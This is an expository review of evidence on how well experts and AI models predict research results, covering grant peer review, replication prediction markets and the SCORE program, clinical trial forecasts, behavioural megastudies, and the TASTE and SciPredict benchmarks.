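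The comparison between panels covers only 12 proposals, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 also did not agree with each other meaningfully more after their internal discussions.

Agreement within a single panel is weak evidence that discussion improves its decisions. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a national funder whose reviewers appeared to agree more after a discussion that included patients and other non-scientists. Only 13 of the top 25 proposals after the discussion had been in the top 25 before it, and a second panel would be needed to tell whether the new list was better. Keeping groups separate and combining their scores is more promising. *What works for peer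 review and decision-making in research funding* reports that in a randomized trial at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, using two independent panels made funding decisions more reliable.

### Do better scores lead to better research?

The main evidence that grant scores predict results comes from *Big names or big ideas* by Li and Agha (2015), which Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents with notes for students. Li and Agha examined about 130,000 NIH-funded grants. Scores one standard deviation worse were associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. This relationship held after they adjusted for applicants' publications, previous grants and institutions, so reviewers seemed to detect something beyond reputation.

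Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They included only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or lower (lower is better), because the agency now funds few applications with worse scores. Within this group, scores poorly predicted which grants would be productive. *Research Funding*, an article arguing for a lottery, describes these predictions as scarcely better than chance and the differences in median productivity as trivial. It also cites two smaller studies of NIH grants, covering more than 400 renewals and 1,492 grants respectively, that found little predictive power.

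Both analyses can be right, because the same reviewers can look useful for coarse sorting and nearly useless for fine ranking. Suppose scores and results follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3 across all applications. A randomly chosen application from the top fifth by score will then turn out better than one from the rest about 65% of the time. One from the top tenth will turn out better than one from the second tenth only about 56% of the time. Within the top fifth, the correlation drops to about 0.15.

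The comparison also depends on the statistic used. A few grants produce a very large share of citations, so high-scoring grants can have a higher average even when the typical one does no better. And with more than 100,000 grants, a study can detect a difference in averages that is too small to be much help to someone choosing between two proposals.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* examined how often pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but on only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap is due to chance, because reviewers who consider few applications good enough will often reject the same ones by coincidence.

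Reviewers' scores can still predict citations to some extent among funded proposals. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 grants selected from 2,063 applications (11%). Even in this highly selected group, grants with better average scores later collected more citations. A typical application had 10 reviewers, so its average was probably more reliable than one based on three. The study also tested whether disagreement among reviewers is a sign of a risky but high-impact idea, and found no association between disagreement and citations.

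None of these studies can show how the rejected proposals would have done. Cortes and Lawrence could trace many rejected NeurIPS papers because the papers already existed, but a rejected proposal often leaves nothing to trace. Studies of funded grants therefore miss most of reviewers' skill if reviewers are best at spotting weak proposals. They also miss reviewers' worst mistakes if reviewers turn down the most original ideas. The outcome measured is usually citations or publications, not whether the idea worked as planned.

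### Lotteries

If reviewers can sort proposals into broad quality groups but can't make fine distinctions within them, a funder could ask them only to remove the weak proposals, and then choose among the rest by lottery. *Research Funding* argues for this approach at the NIH, and Forscher and colleagues also suggest it. Funders including New Zealand's Health Research Council, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy have used partial lotteries.

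Such a lottery ignores some of the information in reviewers' scores. Suppose a funder can support a tenth of its applications, and scores predict results equally well throughout the range. Funding the top tenth would then give better results than choosing at random from all applications, and drawing lots among the top fifth would keep about 80% of that improvement. The loss may be acceptable if the lottery reduces bias or the effort spent on fine distinctions. It would be larger if reviewers were better at recognizing the best proposals than this example assumes. A lottery would also help settle whether they are, because it would fund proposals with different scores at the same rate, allowing a fair comparison of their results.

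Another reform has applicants review one another's proposals. *Applicants as reviewers* evaluated this method in a competition with 140 proposals. The applicants' scores averaged 5.81, close to the average of 5.91 that a conventional panel gave the 70 proposals on its shortlist. Similar averages don't show that the two groups preferred the same proposals, and neither group's scores were compared with later results. The applicants spent 1,763 hours in total, compared with 279 for the panel, but they wrote about ten times as many reviews.

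### AI safety proposals

The newest evidence on agreement comes from AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can predict which research proposals experienced researchers prefer. To build the test, they first had to find proposals on which researchers agreed.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, wrote proposals in response to 45 research questions, most of them derived from proposals by human researchers. The model generated 80 candidates per question, and a series of filters reduced these to three, for a total of 135 short proposals. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers first assessed each question's proposals alone, then split into two pairs, discussed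 their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Before discussion they agreed 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. This limits how accurate they could have been. If each researcher has the same probability p of picking the truly better proposal, and their errors are independent, then:

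agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With 53% agreement, a typical researcher would have picked the better proposal only about 62% of the time, even if the researchers' shared standard was exactly right. The filtering may have made the task harder by removing the worst proposals. Of the researchers' scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3.

Discussion alone did not help. Across all confidence levels, agreement between the pairs fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. Only the judgments made with strong confidence improved, from 59% to 68%:

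| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The 68% comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, because the filter discarded the rest. With so few comparisons, the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance. Averaging the discussion partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so discussion may have done more than combine two opinions, but the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons. Discussion may also have helped the researchers recognize which of their opinions were well founded, without making their opinions better overall.

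In both TASTE and the NIH panel experiment, discussion did not bring separate groups closer to agreement, so their results are more alike than they first appear. TASTE compared researchers with people outside their own discussion, which corresponds to measuring agreement between NIH panels. TASTE's figure was better only because of the confidence filter. Pier and colleagues did not sort their panels' scores by confidence, so nobody knows whether the same filter would have worked there.

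To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. Only 19 of these pairs answered the same question, so the team also paired proposals that answered different questions. They then limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total.

When two proposals addressed different questions, often no other researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. For example, if one researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2, they drew a score for A from someone outside that researcher's discussion of A, and a score for B from someone outside the discussion of B. They counted it as agreement if the score drawn for A was higher. Agreement was 77%, excluding ties. Baig and colleagues think this is a slight underestimate,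 because differences between harsh and lenient scorers add noise. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The 77% covers only pairs about which one researcher was sure and saw a large difference, so it doesn't measure how often researchers would agree about an ordinary pair. It also largely reflects the tastes of two of the ten researchers, who supplied 65 of the 92 preferences. The figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if different pairs had been dropped to enforce the limit on appearances.

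Recordings of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. The most common, at 23%, was that the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about facts, and more careful reading could prevent the misreadings, but neither would resolve differences in priorities.

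The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most models scored close to chance. Fable 5 matched 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only about a quarter of the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. The instructions told both researchers and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. The researchers also had one advantage over the models, which worked alone, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague.

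Baig and colleagues describe the 77% as the researchers' estimated accuracy, but nobody carried out any of the proposals, so it measures only agreement.

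## Forecasts of which published findings will replicate

Researchers who study grant review rarely have a clear outcome to compare the scores with, but replication projects provide one for predictions about published findings. Since 2012, scientists have repeated hundreds of published studies with new data, and several teams have asked other scientists to predict the results in advance. In most of these projects, a finding counts as replicated if the new study shows an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, so a smaller p-value means stronger evidence.

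### How a replication market works

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) tested whether psychologists could predict which of 44 studies from three leading psychology journals would replicate. Other teams were about to repeat the studies. The psychologists ranged from graduate students to professors and took part in two rounds, each with just under 50 active traders. They first stated in a survey how likely each study was to replicate. They then received $100 each and spent two weeks trading contracts that would pay $1 if a given study replicated and nothing if it didn't.

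Someone who thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating values its contract at 70 cents. If the price is 50 cents, that person expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the price is too high can bet that the study won't replicate, which pushes the price down. The final price therefore serves as the group's estimate of the study's chance of replicating.

In a small market, a buyer might not find a seller, so a computer program always offered to trade, at a price of

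price = e^(s/100) / (e^(s/100) + 1)

where s is the number of success contracts the program has sold, minus any it has bought back or sold on failure. At the start s is 0 and the price is 50 cents. Suppose a trader now spends $10 on success. The price rises as she buys, so she gets about 19 contracts at an average of 52 cents, and the price ends at about 55 cents. If the study replicates, she collects $19 and makes a profit of $9. If it fails, she loses her $10. If the true probability is 70%, she can expect to gain about $3.

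She would gain on average by buying more until the price reached 70 cents, which would take about $51. But she has only $100 to spend across more than 20 studies, so she will probably stop earlier. Prices therefore depend on how much people are willing to stake as well as on what they believe.

Traders could not bet on replications they were helping to run. When the markets closed, the replication teams already knew nine of the results, but they had agreed to keep them secret.

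### Four projects and 103 findings

Of the 41 replications finished in time for the 2015 paper, 16 succeeded, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right 61% of the time. If we read a price above 50 cents as a prediction of success, the market was right about 29 of the 41 (71%). The average survey answer was right about 23 of 40 (58%), and giving more weight to people who said they knew the topic well reduced this to 50%. The market's accuracy fell from 20 of 23 in the first round to 9 of 18 in the second, though Dreber and colleagues note that this may be chance.

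Three similar projects followed. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two top economics journals. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals. Forsell and colleagues (2019) published forecasts for 24 findings from Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology studies. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the data from all four projects, leaving out one psychology study that had no usable survey forecasts.

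| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Market right | Survey right | Right if always guessing the project's commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 40 | 15 (38%) | 56% | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) | 25 (63%) |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 11 (61%) | 75% | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 13 (62%) | 63% | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) | 13 (62%) |
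| Many Labs 2, 2019 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 64% | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) | 13 (54%) |
| All four | 103 | 50 (49%) | 63% | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) | 62 (60%) |

The markets' 73% accuracy is clearly better than guessing. It is less impressive next to the 60% in the last column, which comes from always predicting the more common outcome, though that strategy requires knowing in advance which outcome will be more common. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.58, which is high compared with anything in the research on grants.

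The forecasters were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Prices below 50 cents were much more informative than higher ones. Of the 31 findings priced below 50 cents, 28 failed to replicate, while 47 of the 72 with higher prices replicated.

Some of these errors may have occurred because the replications were too small to detect real effects. Most replications in the 2015 and 2016 projects had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, and if the true effect were half as large, that chance would fall to about 37%. A forecaster who correctly believed in such an effect would usually be marked wrong. The 2018 project used much larger samples, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size, and its forecasts were the most accurate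 of the four. It covered only 21 findings, however, so that could also be luck.

It is not clear that trading was necessary, because the survey answers already contained most of the information in the market prices. The markets got seven more findings right than the surveys, a difference that could be due to chance. Market prices had a mean error of 0.38, compared with 0.42 for the average survey answer, mainly because the prices were further from 50%. But Gordon and colleagues reduced the survey's error to 0.39 by using the share of respondents who thought replication more likely than not.

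### The SCORE program

The largest test so far is SCORE, a program funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 social science papers. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS held structured discussions of each claim in small groups and then combined the members' estimates mathematically.

In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Twardy, who led Replication Markets, thought that forecasts should be able to reach 80% to 90% accuracy, partly because traders in the earlier markets had received no feedback. The final results were no better than before. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, report that Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. They could check the forecasts against only 37 replications,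 so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The figures of 76% and 78% in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) are the top of each team's range.

They also report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed. This measure is useful for comparison with studies of idea pairs. Guessing gives 0.5, and both teams scored 0.76.

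*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate claims from 164 papers. About half succeeded (49%), as in the earlier projects.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, tested forecasts of replications of classic articles on social psychology and decision-making. Their market did about as well as earlier ones. They concluded that the predictions were far from perfect and that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting its result.

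### Forecasts by AI

SCORE also funded three AI systems to predict which findings would replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems learned to imitate the experts' assessments to a modest degree but could not tell findings that replicated from those that did not.

The Center for Open Science, which had coordinated SCORE's replications, then ran a public competition in three rounds from 2025 to 2026. Outside teams received data from past replications to train on. They then had to estimate the probability that each new claim would replicate, using any automated method, including language models. The Center scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

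| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the fifth rated most likely to replicate | Replication rate of the fifth rated least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | about 4 points higher than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, and the teams received the first round's results before the second round, which probably helped them. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on those two rounds, reports a median AUC of 0.53 in the first and 0.66 in the second. It also reports that the best models in the second round matched or beat earlier predictions for the same claims, depending on which claims are compared.

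The third round moved to research on health behavior, where the models did less well. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* attributes much of the decline to poor calibration. The models still separated strong claims from weak ones, but they gave many claims a high chance of replicating, and too few of those did. As a result, seven of the 15 teams did worse than if they had predicted 50% for every claim. The Center suggests that the teams may have expected a replication rate close to the earlier rounds' 52% and 55%, but the actual rate was 46%.

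### The failure in cancer research

The best-known failure of these forecasts comes from laboratory research on cancer, mostly on cells and mice. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin and colleagues (2017) asked cancer researchers to forecast the first six studies in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated experiments from influential papers. On average, the researchers gave the studies a 75% chance of finding a statistically significant effect again. None of the five studies that had reported results by the time of the paper found one.

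A forecaster who gives each of five studies a 75% chance of replicating gets a Brier score of 0.56 when all five fail, more than twice as bad as the score for always saying 50%. If each study really had a 75% chance, and their results were independent, all five would fail only about once in a thousand times. If the chance was 49%, as in SCORE, all five would fail about 3% of the time, and at 40%, about 8%. The results are therefore strong evidence that the forecasters were overconfident, but much weaker evidence that cancer research is less replicable than psychology.

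The cancer researchers' forecasts are not evidence about whether they can tell good studies from bad ones, because every study failed to replicate and there were no successes to rank above the failures. The social scientists were also too optimistic, and would have looked just as bad if researchers had tested them only on findings that failed.

Still, the cancer researchers may well have had a harder task. Replications in this field can fail because the methods are difficult to repeat, so forecasters have to predict whether that will happen as well as whether the original finding is true. The published papers also gave them less information. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, found that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments they had planned to repeat. Partly for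 this reason, the project repeated only 50 of them.

Benjamin and colleagues also found that researchers with more highly cited work made better forecasts, while those who knew more about the specific topic made worse ones. This fits with the 2015 psychology survey, where weighting answers by self-rated expertise didn't improve the forecasts. People who work on a topic may be more inclined to believe its published results.

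### What the forecasters know

A forecaster in these projects can look at how strong the original evidence was and how plausible the claim seems. The strength of the evidence is easy to measure. If a study has a p-value of 0.05 and its estimate of the effect is exactly right, an identical study has a 50% chance of reaching significance again. With a p-value of 0.005, the chance is 80%. The real chances are usually lower because journals prefer significant results, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to reach significance.

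Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) turned this into a rule that predicts success if the p-value is below 0.005 and failure otherwise. The rule, which can be applied without understanding the study, was right about 74 of the 103 findings, one fewer than the markets.

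*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for a statistical model trained on past replications. The model was right 70% of the time, and 71% in a test on new replications. In the 2016 economics project, the original p-values and sample sizes tracked the outcomes more closely than the forecasts did. Only one of the eight studies with an original p-value below 0.01 failed to replicate.

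Dreber and colleagues found that prices in their markets were only weakly correlated (0.26) with the strength of the original evidence, measured by a rescaled p-value. Together, this measure and the statistical power of the replication (its chance of detecting the effect) explained about 15% of the variation in prices, so the traders were mostly using something else. They seem to have given the p-values too little weight. Replication Index found that the price and the p-value each added information to the other. Among findings with the same market forecast, the odds of replication were about four times higher for those with a p-value below 0.005.

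Plausibility could well explain the rest. In a study described in Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean if the Public Is Decent at Predicting Replication* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to judge 27 well-known findings from short descriptions. They were right 59% of the time. Also telling them how strong the original evidence was raised their accuracy to 67%, about the same as in the four projects' surveys of scientists, which covered a different set of findings.

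Experience may not improve forecasts much either. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared beginners with more experienced forecasters on early pandemic research. Of the 29 claims later tested, the beginners classified 69% correctly and the experienced group 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

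### What is left without the data

Replication forecasts are the best-known evidence that scientists have some ability to predict research results. But every forecast concerned a study that had already worked once, and someone judging an untried idea has no earlier result to go on. Dreber and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much that earlier result matters.

Suppose the market price is 55%, and the replication has a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it is real and a 5% chance of a false positive if it is not. The price should then equal 0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the effect is real. Solving for p gives

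p = (0.55 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.59

This 59% is the probability after the original study. To get the probability before the study, we remove its evidence. If the original had a 75% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, its positive result multiplied the odds that the effect was real by 15 (0.75 / 0.05). The odds after the study were 0.59 to 0.41, or about 1.4, so the odds before it were about 0.095, or a probability of 9%.

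Dreber and colleagues estimated how likely the hypothesis in each of the 44 studies was to be true. The median probability was 9% before the original study and 56% after it. A successful replication raised the median to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%. By these estimates, the first test typically changed a hypothesis's probability by far more than most hypotheses differed in plausibility beforehand.

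The 9% is probably too low because it is based on the assumption that a false hypothesis had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result. Researchers who try several analyses and report the best one can raise that chance considerably. If it was 20%, the same market price would imply a starting probability of about 28%. These starting probabilities are inferred from market prices. Nobody asked the traders for them, and no experiment has tested them.

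Even so, an expert judging an untried idea is roughly where these traders would have been without the original study's results. The expert has no p-value, and the simple rule based on it did nearly as well as the markets. The pool of ideas also differs, because few ideas that failed the first time reach replication projects or conference committees. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) raise the related problem that repeating positive findings in cancer research doesn't show how well scientists decide which effects to abandon.

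Of the skills used to forecast replication, judging plausibility is the most likely to carry over to unpublished ideas. The laypeople's 59% accuracy roughly indicates how well people can forecast from plausibility alone, although they knew that each finding had been published, and experts may do better. To measure this skill without help from earlier results, researchers have to collect forecasts of experiments that nobody has run.

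## Forecasts of new experiments outside AI

Researchers have collected forecasts of new experiments in economics, medicine and the natural sciences. Technology companies and medical researchers have also tested thousands of ideas that experts thought promising, and their records show how often such ideas succeed.

### How often promising ideas succeed

Technology companies test changes to their websites with controlled experiments. They randomly assign users to the current or new version and compare a measure such as clicks or revenue. Kohavi (2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) add, in slides about the same experiments, that another third made no statistically significant difference and the last third made things significantly worse. Microsoft Bing's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*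 (2013) reports an even lower success rate for the company's search engine, which engineers had already spent years improving. Kohavi also quotes an estimate that about 10% of Google's roughly 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to business changes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the success rates, because a company may reject a change that works but costs too much.

Building a feature takes engineers' time, so companies mostly test ideas that somebody has already judged worthwhile. The success rate of these ideas doesn't show how good the selection was. Microsoft's teams did no better than random selection if a third of all proposed ideas would have worked, but they chose very well if only 5% would have. To find out, a company would have to test some of the ideas it had rejected.

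*Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a 2012 proposal to change how Bing displayed ad headlines. It needed only a few days of work, but managers gave it low priority among hundreds of proposals. Months later an engineer tested it anyway, and it raised revenue by about 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Like the famous papers that conferences once rejected, this case can't show how often experts underrate good ideas.

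New medical treatments have a somewhat similar record. Djulbegovic and colleagues analyzed 624 large randomized trials of cancer treatments, sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute and published between 1955 and 2006. *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial* reports that, overall, the experimental treatment had a 41% probability of success and the standard treatment 59%.

This rate is not directly comparable with Microsoft's, because researchers measure success in several ways. *A Social Network Analysis of Treatment Discoveries in Cancer* lists three: counting statistically significant results, asking which treatment the investigators preferred overall, and combining survival data. A trial without a significant result may also provide little evidence about the treatment, so Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, separate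 trials that ruled out a worthwhile benefit from inconclusive ones.

The way medical trials are selected also makes their results hard to predict. Doctors generally consider it ethical to assign patients at random only when they are unsure which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Patients apply a similar rule. *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial* cites evidence that fewer than 3% of patients would accept random assignment if one treatment had more than an 80% chance of being better. Treatments that are clearly promising or clearly hopeless should therefore rarely reach a randomized trial. We would expect this selection to produce a success rate near 50% even if doctors were good at predicting the cases it excludes.

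### Doctors forecasting clinical trials

In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin and colleagues, who had earlier collected the overconfident forecasts of cancer replications, asked 137 cancer specialists for the probability that ongoing trials in their own specialties would achieve their main goal. The specialists got the overall success rate about right, with an average forecast of 34% when 40% of the trials succeeded. But they could not tell which trials would succeed. A successful trial had a higher forecast than an unsuccessful one only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

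The number of trials was small, and equipoise, the requirement that experts be unsure which treatment is better, had probably excluded those with easily predicted results. Even so, doctors' forecasts would be most useful for decisions like these, where the answer isn't obvious.

Researchers who run trials may know more about them than other specialists do, but they also have reasons to be optimistic. In *Principal Investigators Over-Optimistically Forecast Scientific and Operational Outcomes for Clinical Trials* (2022), Benjamin and colleagues report forecasts that 740 lead investigators made soon after registering their own trials. The investigators ranked the trials fairly well. When a successful trial was compared with an unsuccessful one, the successful trial had the higher forecast 76% of the time, the same rate as for the teams that forecast replications in the SCORE program. But their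 probabilities were too high, so their average Brier score was 0.25, no better than always answering 50%.

The investigators ranked their trials better than the cancer specialists did, but not necessarily because they were more skilled. Their trials came from many fields and probably differed more in their chances of success, which makes ranking easier. A funder could still have used their forecasts to compare trials, but would have been misled by taking each probability at face value.

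### Fifteen ways to motivate people

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) is the most detailed study of who forecasts well. Nearly 10,000 people recruited online pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. Each person did one of 18 versions of the task, with about 550 people per version. The versions differed in essentially one paragraph of instructions. Some offered money for a high score, while others offered a donation to charity or a comparison with other participants.

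DellaVigna and Pope then asked 208 academics, mostly behavioral economists and psychologists, to forecast the average score in 15 of the versions. The academics saw the results of the other three, which paid nothing extra, 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points. The experiment had already finished, but DellaVigna and Pope did not look at the results of the 15 versions until they had collected the forecasts. Five forecasters, drawn at random, received up to $1,000 each, depending on their accuracy.

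The average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77 and missed the true score by only 93 points, about 5%. A typical individual missed by 169 points, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of individuals. Averaging the forecasts of five experts reduced the error to 114 points, and averaging 20 reduced it to 99.

These numbers fit a simple model in which part of each expert's error is shared by all the experts and the rest is independent. Averaging shrinks only the independent part:

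error of the average of n experts ≈ √(93² + (169² − 93²) / n)

The formula gives an error of 112 points for five experts and 98 for 20, close to the actual figures. Five opinions therefore provide most of the benefit of averaging, and even a very large panel would be off by about 93 points. The experts' average forecast was off by more than 200 points for one version, which offered very low pay.

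When choosing between ideas, knowing which is better matters more than knowing the exact size of each effect. Individual experts did much less well at ranking. The correlation between an expert's ranking of the 15 versions and the true ranking was about 0.4 on average, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average forecast. If forecasts and results follow bell curves, a typical expert would pick the better of two versions about 64% of the time, and the average forecast about 82% of the time.

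Experts with stronger credentials did not forecast more accurately. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited experts were the most accurate. Experts who had written a paper on the topic of a particular version did not forecast that version better, and the data were precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 5%. Experience with the online platform made no difference either.

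DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from students and from workers on the platform. Undergraduates, business students and the online workers predicted the scores less accurately than the experts, mainly because they expected everyone to press fewer keys, but they ranked the versions about as well. Doctoral students predicted the scores at least as well as the experts and ranked the versions better. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results. Expertise may still help with other kinds of research, because anyone can imagine whether a bonus would make them press keys faster, but few people have any intuition about a new way to train a language model.

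How well people did on one forecast best predicted their accuracy on the others. One version of the experiment paid 4 cents per 100 points, and its result was easy to estimate from the 1-cent and 10-cent results. People who estimated it well also forecast the other versions more accurately. Using measures like this, DellaVigna and Pope could select a fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students who, as a group, were 15% more accurate than the experts. The method helped much less in finding the best forecasters among the experts.

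The experts didn't know most of this. They expected highly cited researchers to do better and doctoral students to do worse. They also had only a limited sense of their own accuracy. Forecasters estimated how many of their 15 forecasts would be within 100 points of the truth, and these estimates were a weaker guide to accuracy for experts than for students and online workers. In all the groups, the estimates were a poor guide to how well people had ranked the versions.

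In a later study, described in a Chicago Booth article on experts' predictions of test results, DellaVigna and Pope varied the participants and the task. The results held up well, and were more consistent across groups of participants than experts had expected. Experts can therefore also misjudge how well a known result will carry over to a new setting.

### A contest between gym programs

*Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman et al., 2021) reports a much larger experiment with a less encouraging result. Teams of scientists designed 54 four-week programs to get people to exercise more, and Milkman and colleagues tested them all at once on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful program offered small rewards for returning to the gym after a missed workout.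 Outside judges, including public health professors and specialists in applied behavioral science, failed to predict which programs would work best.

One likely reason averaging worked so well for the key-pressing task and failed here is that the key-pressing incentives differed more in their effects. Some versions offered money and others offered nothing, and the forecasters had three results to start from. The gym programs were all serious attempts to solve the same problem, designed by people with similar training, so their true effects may have been close together.

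Noise in the results also makes forecasters look less accurate than they are. With about 1,100 people per program, some of the measured difference between programs was due to luck. If luck accounted for half of the variation in measured effects, even perfect forecasts of the true effects would correlate with the results at only 0.71. Luck alone could explain a correlation near zero only if the programs were almost equally effective, in which case the judges' failure to pick the best one would hardly matter.

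A research manager's choice is often more like the gym contest than the key-pressing task. Once an initial screening has removed the obviously poor proposals for a given goal, the differences between the remaining ones may be too small for anyone to predict.

### Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology

*SciPredict* covers experiments where everyday intuition helps much less. Specialists wrote 405 questions based on papers that appeared after March 2025, half of them in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Each question describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, and the forecaster predicts the result. In one, researchers teach mice to fear a place, then switch dopamine signals to two parts of the brain on or off. The forecaster must predict how each change affects how quickly the fear fades.

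A separate group of specialists, three quarters of them with doctorates, together gave one answer to each of the 405 questions and got 82 right, or 20%. The organizers matched people to questions by field, but not always closely. For example, the specialties listed for those matched to quantum physics include zoology. Fifteen language models scored between 14% and 26%.

The average is low partly because of how the questions were scored:

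- On the 162 multiple-choice questions, experts were right 27% of the time. With three or four options each, guessing would give 25% to 33%.
- On the 131 questions that asked for a written answer, they were right 22% of the time. An answer had to meet every criterion on a list, and the question about the mice has seven. A forecaster with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would get full marks only 21% of the time.
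- On the 112 questions that asked for a number, they were right 9% of the time. The accepted range was often narrow. One question about an optical device accepted only answers between 7.2 and 8.8 decibels, so someone who correctly expected a large effect but answered 6 would have been wrong.

A score of 20% here is therefore not worse than 60% on a test with two options. The multiple-choice result, which is the easiest to interpret, is poor. When the experts tried again with a list of relevant background facts, their score rose by less than one percentage point, while the models gained about three points on average.

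The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose steeply with this rating. The last column gives the accuracy of one of the models, Claude Opus 4.5, on the same questions:

| Experts' rating of how predictable the result was | Questions | Experts right | Experts' accuracy | Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
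| 1 (impossible without the experiment) | 65 | 2 | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 135 | 8 | 6% | 19% |
| 3 | 49 | 6 | 12% | 15% |
| 4 | 107 | 29 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 (very feasible) | 49 | 37 | 76% | 48% |
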